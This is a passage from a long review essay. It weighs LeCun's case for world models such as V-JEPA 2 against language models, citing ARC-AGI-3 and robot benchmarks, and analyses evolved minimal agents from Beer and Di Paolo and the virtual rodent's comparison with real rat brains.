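The people whose actions were recorded also had reasons for acting as they did. If an operator only ever pulls drawers that they know to be unlocked, the recordings will make it look as if pulling always opens a drawer. The model can learn the true effect of pulling if it has the information the operator used to decide, or if the recordings include enough failures. Otherwise it still has the umbrella problem, even though the actions are recorded.

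A video model on its own doesn't act. Other people choose the clips V-JEPA 2 receives, and its predictions don't affect which clip comes next. This hardly counts as sensing, since even the passive kitten could turn its head. Genie does respond to actions, but a person or agent takes them, and Genie simulates the surroundings. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 simulates the results of an agent's actions without any information about the agent's goal, as any other environment would.

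When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a camera, a planner and an arm, the combined system had a closed sensorimotor loop in the physical world. But it didn't learn from its own movements, so when the robot's base was out of the camera's view, the model couldn't reliably determine which direction in the picture corresponded to "left" for the arm. An animal could find out by moving its arm and watching where it went, but the model's weights were fixed, so Assran and colleagues moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

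## Does the turn from language models to world models meet the objections?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the design behind V-JEPA 2. He thinks that larger language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that researchers should build world models instead. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, presented a world model as the foundation of any system that reasons, plans and acts in the real world.

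Investors have since put more than two billion dollars into two companies pursuing the idea. Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped teach computers to recognise objects, co-founded World Labs in 2024. It had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and started AMI Labs in Paris. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in seed funding in March 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would start with fundamental research and would not have a product within months.

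World Labs has released more than AMI Labs. Its first product, Marble, creates 3D scenes, and its *Atlas* (2026) announced a model that generates up to a minute of video and reconstructs real places from photographs. In late September, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares and expected to close the deal by the end of the year, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. AMI Labs appears to have released no model by December 2026. That September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was still researching and building, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former team built at Meta, is therefore still the fullest public test of his approach.

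### LeCun's argument

LeCun's argument starts from planning. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on the dispute, quotes him as saying that he can't imagine a truly intelligent agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions. The theorem by Richens and colleagues partly supports him, because it shows that an agent competent at long enough goals must have learned how its environment responds. But the theorem doesn't establish where that knowledge has to come from, so an agent that learned it from text would satisfy the theorem too.

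LeCun therefore also needs the premise that text can't supply this knowledge because it only describes the world. 蒋's example mostly shows a difference in style. Asked what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table, a chatbot may write several hundred words about gravitational energy and stress waves, while a five-year-old says that it breaks, but the chatbot knows that too. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a better example in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Picking up a coffee mug depends on the geometry of the mug, the movement of the hand and the contact between them, which people rarely write down.

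*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's claim that a child learns more by watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A rough calculation compares how much data each receives. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has had about 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of three bytes each receives 6 × 10¹³ bytes, about half as much. If the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second, the child receives about 19 times as much data as the model.

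Bytes measure only the volume of data, though. Much of what a child sees is the same kitchen wall from slightly different angles, whereas people wrote most text to record something they thought worth recording. The comparison also implies that a model trained on enough video should match a child. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, and the video generator Cosmos on more than 1,200 times as many, yet Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. A child blind from birth gets no data through the optic nerves and still learns that cups fall and doors open. LeCun could reply that touch also carries a great deal of data, but a child mostly gets that data by reaching for things. This suggests that the toddler's advantage comes at least partly from acting, which the byte count leaves out.

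LeCun's remaining premise, which also underlies V-JEPA 2, is that a model should predict an abstract description instead of every detail. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) extend it to language models in *Embodied AI Agents*, arguing that a model trained to predict the next word also takes in too much detail and misses what planning requires. Danijar Hafner doubts that a world model should compress reality this far. He points out that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in a compressed form. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on such models, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a model keeps is useful.

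LeCun concludes that scaling up language models won't be enough. He treats a world model as one necessary part of an intelligent system.

### Which demands the argument reaches

LeCun wants a system's predictions to depend on its own actions, which is relevant to the demand for a closed sensorimotor loop. He also wants it to learn from camera data instead of descriptions, which is relevant to the demand for contact with the real world. But he asks for less contact than Brooks did, because a model trained on recordings has access only to the world as it was when it was filmed.

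The argument doesn't address stakes. A system could predict perfectly that a glass will break and have no reason to prevent it. LeCun's 2022 design includes a component that assigns a cost to each predicted outcome, which can reflect things such as low energy or damage to the robot. But designers write those costs, so they work much like the reward in Dreamer.

The argument does not address relevance, because an abstract description can keep or drop features for reasons other than their importance. V-JEPA 2 ignores blades of grass because they are unpredictable, not because they are unimportant. A snake moving in the grass might be just as hard to predict, and it would matter a great deal to an animal. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, makes a related point when he says that people have many models of the world and switch between them according to the situation and their goals.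 Choosing between models in this way requires already having goals.

### What people mean by "world model"

The programme is hard to judge partly because its members use the term "world model" differently. Li calls it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". For her, world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle that no camera has captured. LeCun says a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". An architect could use a model in Li's sense to walk through a house before anyone builds it, with no artificial agent involved.

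Companies have a financial reason to use the term loosely, and LeBrun predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that the term now stands for everything current AI systems lack, although researchers haven't settled what such a model should represent. If she is right, the claim that world models will supply what language models lack is trivial.

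Eric Xing and his colleagues tried to narrow the term "world model" in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), they argue that a world model should simulate the possibilities an agent could act on, and that the goal is neither an exhaustive copy of the world nor realistic video. The *Roadmap* itself defines a world model as an agent's internal representation of hidden states, how they produce observations and how actions change them. By this standard, Marble is a 3D generator and Genie 3 is a video-game simulator, as 蒋 puts it. Dreamer 4 qualifies because it is an agent with a world model inside it.

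Xing and LeCun agree on this purpose but disagree on the method. In November 2026, Xing's institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which takes a starting scene and a written description of an action and generates video of what might happen next. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the observation, so that people can check the prediction against what really happens. LeCun's design omits the reconstruction.

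Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, review evidence up to the end of August 2026 and treat world models mainly as part of the environment rather than the agent. On their account, an agent has or receives an objective and selects actions. A world model may help the agent anticipate results or let it practise, but it provides no evidence of goal-directed behaviour until someone tests an agent that acts through it.

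*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of model mathematically. A model of the environment predicts observations given actions, a model of the agent predicts actions given observations, and a joint model predicts the sequence of actions and observations that results when a particular agent and environment interact. The joint model can be much simpler than a full model of the environment, because it only has to cover situations that come up in that interaction. The paper gives an example in which the full environment model needs infinitely many states but a model restricted to those situations needs a finite number.

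Embodiment theorists could welcome this result, because it means that how much of the world an agent has to represent depends on its behavior. A robot that always keeps to the right-hand wall needs no model of the middle of the corridor. But if the robot changes its route, its model no longer covers what it meets.

Marble, like Genie, therefore can't meet the embodiment demands by itself. Fung and colleagues at Meta use "embodied" almost as loosely. They count virtual avatars, such as an animated therapist, but exclude agents that work only on the web and have no visual form. An avatar's face may help people trust it, but the face does none of the sensing or moving that the second demand is about.

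### Language models in unfamiliar games

LeCun's case would be stronger if language models couldn't learn how a new environment responds to them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether they can. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted moves, but no rules and no stated goal. It has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then win. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of moves the agent needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played. A score of 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.

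The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations and moves between the model and the game. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games in the table.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | ARC Prize's official one | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's official one | Semi-private | 7.78% |
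| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | Public | 95.35% (self-reported) |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | Public | about 99% (self-reported) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores date from the same day, so the difference between them doesn't reflect progress. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the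 first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six when it could keep its reasoning. The Standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do with a working memory.

ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra represented the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Schema has other models write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan inside it. These rules are world models by LeCun's own definition, because they let the agent predict what its moves will do. Language models worked them out by playing, without the kind of architecture he says is necessary.

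But the games suit this method unusually well. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize itself says mastering them doesn't prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles in which the same move always has the same result don't capture the complexity of the real world. A few lines of code can fully describe how a coloured block moves, but no comparably short program describes how a wet sponge deforms in the hand. Mitchell worries that language models often fail at spatial problems. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxis gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make detours. That model had only read other people's routes, though, whereas Astra could try a move and see what happened.

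Evidence from robots is newer and more relevant. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses a simulated two-arm robot. Astra scored 29.8% and the previous version of Fable 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. The figures seem to be Anthropic's own, and a test on a simulated robot can't show how the model would handle a real object such as a sponge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts with a 96% success rate on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. Gemini Robotics 2.5 belongs to a family of models developed from a language model.

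These results weaken the link between LeCun's programme and the embodiment objections. Astra had a closed loop in the puzzle games, as DreamerV3 did in *Minecraft*, and the Mercedes robots had both a closed loop and contact with real objects. The systems got these from a connection to something that responded to their actions, which a language model can also have.

### What would decide between them

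LeCun expects language models to stall on physical skills where the important facts are hard to put into words, and expects models that learn from sensory data to pick up new physical tasks with little practice. Researchers who favour language models expect the same general systems to keep improving with robots as they train on more images and actions. Fable's rise from 27.6% to 64.9% between one version and the next supports the second prediction so far, at least in simulation.

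Language models and world models are also becoming harder to tell apart, since Atlas and PAN 2 accept text and the leading language models accept images. A fair test would therefore have to hold everything constant except the kind of model. Two identical robots could receive the same hours of recorded practice, one using a model that learned mainly from text and the other planning with a model that learned mainly from video. Both would then fold laundry or stack wet dishes in homes new to them. If LeCun is right, the second robot's lead should be largest when practice is scarce and the task is hard to describe.

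The test would need many repetitions, because a robot that succeeds most of the time may still be unreliable. Zhu and Cai make this point about AI agents in general. If failures are independent, a robot that sorts each part correctly 96% of the time has about a 13% chance of sorting 50 parts without a mistake.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) suggests also judging a system by whether it revises its model when the evidence contradicts it. V-JEPA 2 couldn't learn from a dropped cup because its weights were fixed. Astra revised its rules as it played, but only within a game. A robot that carried what it learned from one home to the next would be better evidence for either camp than another high score on a fixed set of tasks.

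## Why do enactivists simulate agents, and what do their simulations show?

Nobody can trace step by step how a model as large as Astra or V-JEPA 2 arrives at a particular action. For about thirty years, some enactivists and researchers close to them have worked with much smaller systems, simulated agents that have a dozen or so neurons and one simple task. They use these agents to argue about minds, even though they usually deny that the agents have minds.

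### Evolving a controller

Their usual method is evolutionary robotics. A researcher chooses a body, a task and the layout of a small neural network, but not the strengths of its connections. A program creates a population of networks with random connection strengths, lets each one control the body in a simulated world, and scores its performance. It then copies the best networks with small random mutations and tests the copies. After tens or thousands of generations, the researcher studies how the best agent's network, body and surroundings work together. Some researchers also load evolved networks into physical robots.

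The score depends only on what the agent does, so the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the network should contain a map or a category, and can check afterwards whether it does.

Researchers still have a lot of influence over what evolves, because they choose how to score the agents. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, describe an experiment in which Tuci, Quinn and Harvey wanted robots to learn what a landmark meant. The robot had to find a goal that it couldn't see from a distance. In half the tests a light stood next to the goal, and in the other half it stood far away. A robot could visit the light once, learn which kind of test it was in, and use the light from then on. But when the score counted only how often the robot found the goal, the robots evolved a fixed habit, such as always going left, which works half the time. Learning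 evolved only after the experimenters gave early generations extra points for approaching the light.

### Beer's catching agent

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer analyzed one evolved agent in detail. The agent is a circle 30 units wide that slides left and right while objects fall towards it one at a time. It has to catch circles, also 30 units wide, and avoid diamonds with sides of 30 units, which measure about 42 from corner to corner.

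The agent's eye consists of seven rays that fan out over 30 degrees. When a ray hits an object, it sends a signal to its own sensory neuron, and the signal is stronger the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also feed one another. The interneurons drive two motor neurons, and the difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's speed. Each neuron follows this equation:

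τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and dsᵢ/dt is how fast it changes. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, and Iᵢ is the signal from a ray, if the neuron receives one. The bias θ and the gain g set how easily and how sharply a neuron responds, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The time constant τ sets how slowly the neuron reacts, so a neuron with a large τ is still affected by what the rays detected a moment ago.

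Evolution set the weights, biases, time constants and the sensors' gain. Each candidate faced 24 falling objects, and its fitness was its average score:

fitness = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₄) / 24, where p = 1 − |d| for a circle and p = |d| for a diamond

Here d is the horizontal distance between the agent and the object at the end of the fall, scaled so that 1 is a complete miss. An agent that ends up 0.1 from a circle scores 0.9, and one that ends up 0.1 from a diamond scores 0.1.

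After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 test objects and 97.08% on 10,000 objects at random starting positions. Some of its remaining errors are unavoidable. Its body and network are symmetrical, so it cannot move to either side when a diamond starts exactly overhead, and it catches the diamond.

The agent begins by centring itself under any object, then sweeps from side to side. It sweeps because its neurons respond to the rays with a delay, so it overshoots the middle before turning back. Under a circle the sweeps shrink until the agent settles, while under a diamond it eventually moves away. The sweeping probably helps, because seven rays give a poor picture and a single early snapshot of a circle looks much like one of a diamond.

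Beer then tested the agent as a psychologist might test an animal, by changing the objects' shapes. He found that it responded mainly to width and started avoiding objects when they were about 33 units wide. A corner sticking out on either side made it move away, but the corner pointing towards it made hardly any difference.

To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. The outcome switched back and forth depending on when he made the swap, until the agent had nearly finished moving. If the agent had decided early, later swaps would have had no effect. Beer concludes that it makes little sense to say the agent decided before it acted.

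Most surprisingly, when an object is held still at a height of 75 units, the agent centres itself under a circle and avoids a diamond, but at 50 units it does the opposite. This doesn't matter when objects fall normally, because the agent has already caught the circle or left the diamond by the time the object reaches 50 units. The network therefore sorts shapes correctly only when the object falls at the usual speed and the body moves beneath it. Beer writes that in a very real sense the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds".

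His analysis treats the 14 neuron states and the object's two position coordinates as one system of 16 quantities that change together. From this he worked out that one interneuron stops the last sweep under a circle by inhibiting another. He predicted that briefly cutting that connection would make the agent avoid circles, and it did. Yet he found no neuron or group of neurons that stood for a circle, a corner or the object's width.

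### Clark's objection

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's article, the philosopher Andy Clark asks what would change if a child played the same game. She might move the wrong way, know at once that it was a mistake, and be unable to stop. Clark's everyday example of knowledge failing to control action is someone who reads a "Do Not Flush" sign on a broken toilet, understands it and flushes anyway.

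This can't happen to Beer's agent, because it uses the same few neurons for judging and acting. An observer can learn its judgement only from where it goes. Clark also questions the swapping test, which counts a choice as a decision only if nothing can reverse it. People make firm decisions and then change their minds, and it would be strange to say they hadn't decided.

He suspects that to explain the child, a theorist would have to treat some influences on her movement as special because they work by changing what she believes or remembers. These influences could lie outside her brain, for example if she keeps count on her fingers. But he suspects researchers would find inner states that code for shape in an agent that does know a circle from a diamond.

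Clark admits that he may seem to be moving the goalposts, since critics had earlier asked only for tasks that involve absent objects. Beer also grants part of that earlier criticism, since the falling object is always in his agent's view, and he describes work on short-term memory as the next step. Neither point undermines what he found in this agent, but both limit how far his findings extend to people.

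### What an invented agent can prove

The agent doesn't correspond to any real animal, so its behaviour can't confirm a theory of how any animal sees. Beer compares it to Galileo's frictionless plane. No real surface is frictionless, but imagining one let physicists see that force changes an object's speed and then treat friction as an extra force. He hopes "frictionless brains" will clarify general principles in the same way, but accepts that they won't yield precise predictions that biologists can test.

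But physicists could compare real slopes with the ideal one, and it isn't obvious which principles of behaviour carry over from an invented agent to real ones. Paul Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, worries that behaviour may depend so heavily on a particular body and its surroundings that there are few general principles to find. His title comes from Daniel Dennett's suggestion that researchers invent a whole simple creature, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana, instead of modelling one small part of human thought.

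Fitzpatrick makes the more modest claim that if one simulated agent does a task without a certain ingredient, the task doesn't require it. He evolved his own agents for Beer's task, and they also relied on width. In the one he analysed, he found nothing he was willing to call a representation of shape.

But Beer's results also show why a single agent proves little else. His agent responded to a swapped shape only during a limited early period, then kept to its course. In another agent he evolved, one neuron was highly active for diamonds and quiet for circles. The same task and kind of network produced an agent whose decision stays open almost to the end, one that commits early, and one with something like a diamond detector. Fitzpatrick adds that even the detector would count as a representation only if some part of the agent used it as one. Beer himself says nobody had yet compared many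 successful agents on this task.

### Recovering from inverted vision

Ezequiel Di Paolo, the enactivist who had doubted that a closed sensorimotor loop solves the problem of meaning, evolved agents that can adapt when their senses are disrupted. According to *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), his 2000 model is a minimal replication of an experiment on human adaptation that Taylor published in 1962.

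A robot with a light sensor on each side might be built to turn towards whichever sensor receives more light. If someone swaps the two sensors, the robot will turn away from every light. A network with fixed connections will never correct this. V-JEPA 2's fixed weights caused a similar problem with its robot arm.

Di Paolo's method uses homeostasis, the maintenance of internal conditions within limits, as when a body regulates its temperature. He evolved agents, scoring them on how well they did their task and kept their neurons' firing rates within set bounds. Whenever a neuron's rate left those bounds, its connections changed until the rate returned.

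Di Paolo and Iizuka report that some of the evolved agents could recover from severe sensor or motor disruptions they had not encountered during evolution. In these agents, evolution had linked stable firing rates to successful behaviour. A disruption spoiled the behaviour, which pushed the rates out of bounds, and the network's connections changed until the rates were stable again. Because of the link, this usually restored the behaviour too.

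Such an agent receives no outside signal that it is failing, unlike a policy trained on a reward. It adjusts because its own internal condition has changed, which brings it closer to what enactivists want. But the rule that changes its connections contains nothing about lights or goals, and an agent without the right link could become stable while doing something useless. The designer also chooses the bounds. A neuron that leaves them suffers no damage, a gap that later proposals such as Froese and Ziemke's design principles try to close.

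### Why a module for goals is not autonomy

Di Paolo and Iizuka built one agent to show how not to model autonomy in the enactivists' sense. They evolved a version of Beer's agent with an extra input. The agent caught circles when the input was 0 and diamonds when it was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time over a fairly wide range of object sizes.

They then connected the extra input to a two-neuron circuit that oscillates when the agent sees nothing. When an object appears, the circuit settles on a high or a low output, depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, and an observer might call it capricious. In a loose sense, it sets its own goals, and its choice depends on both its internal state and its surroundings.

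Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that a circuit for choosing goals makes an agent autonomous, because the circuit only takes over the job of a human operator and might as well be in another room, sending instructions by remote control. They conclude that autonomy is a property of a system's organisation, and that adding a component that chooses goals can't produce it.

The remote-control argument is weaker than it looks, since a part of a human brain that worked by radio from another room would still belong to that brain. Their own definition gives a better reason. Nothing the agent does helps keep the circuit going, and the rest of the network would work just as well without the circuit. The parts don't depend on one another the way a cell's membrane and metabolism do.

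In their alternative, a wheeled robot chooses between two kinds of light, A and B. Each neuron has two bands of acceptable firing rates, one for each light, and evolution rewards the robot for staying in the matching band while it approaches that light. Outside the bands, connections change by this rule:

change in connection = η × z × p(z′)

Here z is the firing rate of the sending neuron, z′ is the firing rate of the receiving neuron, and η is a constant that evolution sets. The function p is zero inside either band, so a neuron within its bands keeps its connections.

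Iizuka and Di Paolo offered the robot both lights at random positions 100 times. It approached B for the first 25 or so trials, then A for about 35, and then switched again. To see how firm these choices were, they reran the robot from its state at a given trial with the lights at many different angles. At trial 20 it went to B from nearly every position. At trial 25, around the switch, its choice depended on where the lights were.

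Di Paolo and Iizuka compare this alternation to ordinary life. Someone finishes reading a page, stares idly around the desk, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, notices the garden and decides to go and work in it. The horn would have had no effect while the person was reading. Most evolved robots lack such open periods and keep circling their target, partly because evolution selects for steady behaviour.

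Still, the designers supplied the two bands, just as they supplied the oscillating circuit. The improvement is that the bands shape the behaviour and the behaviour affects whether the neurons stay in them. Di Paolo and Iizuka don't claim that the robot is autonomous, because its bands never develop and its body and network aren't at risk of falling apart.

### Evolved agents that remember

Not every evolved agent supports the view that intelligent behaviour needs no inner model. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, suggest that robotics in Brooks's style stalled because it avoided representations, and they propose a way to measure them. A representation, in their sense, is information about the world that an agent's internal states hold and its current sensor readings do not:

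R = H(E ∣ S) − H(E ∣ S, M)

H measures uncertainty in bits. E is the state of the world, S is what the sensors detect, and M is the state of the rest of the network. Suppose that, given the sensor readings, a block is equally likely to be large or small, which is one bit of uncertainty. If M always indicates the correct size, R is 1. If M indicates the correct size 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and R is about 0.53. A camera scores zero because its internal state comes entirely from its current input.

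Their agents had to tell small blocks from large ones in a taller version of Van Dartel and colleagues' falling-block game. The four sensors have a blind spot in the middle, and only three of the eight possible readings identify the size of the block. Because the blocks fall diagonally, the agent also has to work out the direction and move to where the block will land, and it can do neither from a single sensor reading.

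Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network, an ordinary neural network and a network of logic gates they call a Markov brain, running evolution 200 times for 10,000 generations with each. R rose along with performance in both. Of the 200 Markov brains, 18 played perfectly, while the best neural network got 77 of 80 blocks right. As the Markov brains evolved, the latest sensor readings predicted the agent's next move less well, so its moves depended more on internal states. The networks held more information about the world as it was two steps earlier than about the present.

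At the end of evolution, Markov brains with higher representation (R) tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55, but among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero. Marstaller and colleagues chose which four features of the world to measure, including the block's size and direction.

This is evidence against the idea that evolution on its own will produce agents without inner models. It doesn't contradict Beer's result, because his agent could always see the object and theirs often could not tell what it was seeing. Beer would probably also dispute the word "representation". He warned that if it means only an internal state that correlates with the world, the claim that minds use representations loses its empirical force. His own agent might well score above zero on the measure R, since the state of its slow neurons depends partly on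 what the rays detected earlier.

R also measures something narrower than a world model like Dreamer's. Marstaller and colleagues exclude information about imagined worlds from R, so a high R shows that an agent keeps track of its surroundings but not that it can try out possible futures.

### Models of minds

Enactivists can use these agents without claiming that they think. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (2000), compare simulations to thought experiments, in which a person imagines a situation and works out what must follow. A simulation's results also follow from its premises, but someone has to run the program and analyse what happens because the results aren't obvious. Beer's premises were a body, seven rays and an equation, and few people would have guessed that his agent avoids a circle held 50 units away. We learn about the premises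 from the result, and in this case about the assumption that sorting shapes requires a shape detector. El Skaf and Stuart, in *Thought Experiments and Models*, mention a related argument that the two tools can sometimes do the same job without being interchangeable as sources of knowledge.

According to Silverman and Bullock's *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, some researchers in artificial life go further and treat simulated systems as new data that can help separate what all life shares from the accidents of evolution on Earth. Critics reply that nobody can count a program as a new case of life without an agreed definition of life. Counting a program as a new case of a mind raises the same difficulty.

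So enactivists can consistently simulate agents without claiming that the simulations have minds. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor modelled tides without containing seawater, and Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise distinguish a model of autonomy from an instance of it. But if Beer's agent has no mind, it shows only that a system can sort objects by width without representing them, as a sieve does with gravel. Someone who thinks that minds need representations can accept this result and ask about Clark's child instead.

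Calling simulations thought experiments also doesn't settle whether a simulated mind could be a mind. That depends on whether thinking is more like addition, which a simulated pocket calculator really does, or more like the wetness of a tide, which a simulation doesn't reproduce.

Di Paolo and Iizuka give two kinds of reason for saying that their agents fall short. First, the agents are crude, with fixed bands and a body that never changes, and more detail could fix that. Second, the agents aren't precarious, because their neurons persist whatever happens as the program keeps updating the equations. If the risk of falling apart has to be physical, no amount of added detail would fix this. But Di Paolo and Iizuka don't insist that it has to be physical. They suggest that someone might build an autonomous system that doesn't physically produce itself, and they leave open how far such a system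 could go.

Suppose someone simulated a whole bacterium, molecule by molecule, so that it swam towards sugar, repaired its membrane and broke down when the sugar ran out. Enactivists who require physical precariousness would call it only an excellent model. They could say this before seeing any results, so no simulation could count as evidence against them on this point. Enactivists who think the right organisation is enough would have to find out whether the simulated membrane and metabolism keep each other going or the program maintains them regardless. If they keep each other going, these enactivists could not use the fact that the bacterium is simulated as a reason to deny that sugar means something to it.

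## Does a body in a physics simulator count as a body?

Beer's agent was a circle that slid left and right, so it had a body only in a minimal sense. The virtual rodent, a rat in a physics simulator, is the strongest candidate for a simulated body that counts as one. Researchers have compared the network that controls it with the brains of real rats.

### A rat in a simulator

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) introduced the rodent in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*. They built it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research, using measurements of laboratory rats. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, a later study with the same body, reports that it has 67 bones, with sizes averaged from seven rats. A neural network moves the body through 38 controls. Some of these pull simulated tendons that bend several joints in the tail, spine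 or neck at once.

The rodent sees through a 64-by-64-pixel colour camera on its head. It also receives its joint angles and speeds, the positions of its head and paws relative to its pelvis, signals for balance and acceleration, and readings from touch sensors in its paws. It has no whiskers or sense of smell, although real rats rely heavily on both.

Merel and colleagues trained it on four tasks:

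- Run along a corridor and jump over gaps, with a reward for keeping to a target speed.
- Collect blue orbs in a maze, with a reward for each orb.
- Climb out of a hilly bowl, with a reward that grows with distance from the centre.
- Touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. Each correct touch earns a reward, and a mistimed second touch brings a time-out.

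One policy learned all four tasks by reinforcement learning. It received no signal identifying the task, so its behaviour had to depend on what the camera showed. The bowl was the hardest to learn. Merel and colleagues first trained a specialist policy on it, then used that policy to teach the general one.

The trained rodent reared, jumped, ran, climbed and spun. Its movements didn't match a rat's exactly, but it galloped at the same stride frequency as a real rat, although the rewards had nothing to do with strides. Perhaps a body with a rat's weight and proportions gallops most easily at that frequency. If so, the body helped determine how the rodent moved, as the second embodiment demand requires.

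Merel and colleagues then examined the network with methods that neuroscientists use on animals. Activity in one part of the network changed over one to ten seconds and differed from task to task. Activity in the part nearer the controls changed within a second and was similar whenever the rodent made similar movements, even in different tasks.

### The comparison with real rats

Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) matched the virtual rodent more closely to real rats in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. They used six cameras to film rats moving freely in a circular arena, for 607 hours in total, while electrodes recorded neurons in the rats' brains. Software tracked 23 points on each rat's body and fitted the simulated skeleton to them. The researchers then trained networks on 847 five-second clips, about 70 minutes of movement, to make the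 simulated body copy the rats.

Fifty times a second, the network receives the current state of the simulated body and the poses that the real rat took over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds. It puts out 38 torques, or turning forces, and earns more reward the better the result matches the rat. Engineers call such a network an inverse dynamics model, because it works backwards from a desired movement to the forces that would produce it. For a single joint lifting a limb, this is school physics:

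τ = Iα + mgd

The torque needed to turn a single joint is τ = Iα + mgd, where I is the limb's resistance to turning and α is the desired angular acceleration. The second term is the torque that holds the limb up, where m is its mass, g is the strength of gravity and d is the horizontal distance from the joint to the limb's centre of mass. If the limb's mass doubles, both terms double. The rodent has 74 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, and moving one joint disturbs the others, so its network must learn a much harder function.

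The networks could also copy movements that were not in the training set. Small errors in the body's position accumulated, and the program reset the simulated rodent when it strayed too far from the rat's path.

Three of the rats had electrodes in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in movement and habit, and the other three had them in the motor cortex. For each neuron, Aldarondo and colleagues tested whether features of the real rat's movement, such as its joint angles, speeds and forces, or the activity inside the virtual rodent's network as it copied that movement better predicted the neuron's firing in each 20-millisecond interval. The network's activity predicted firing better in both regions, even though the virtual rodent's movements differed slightly from the real rat's.

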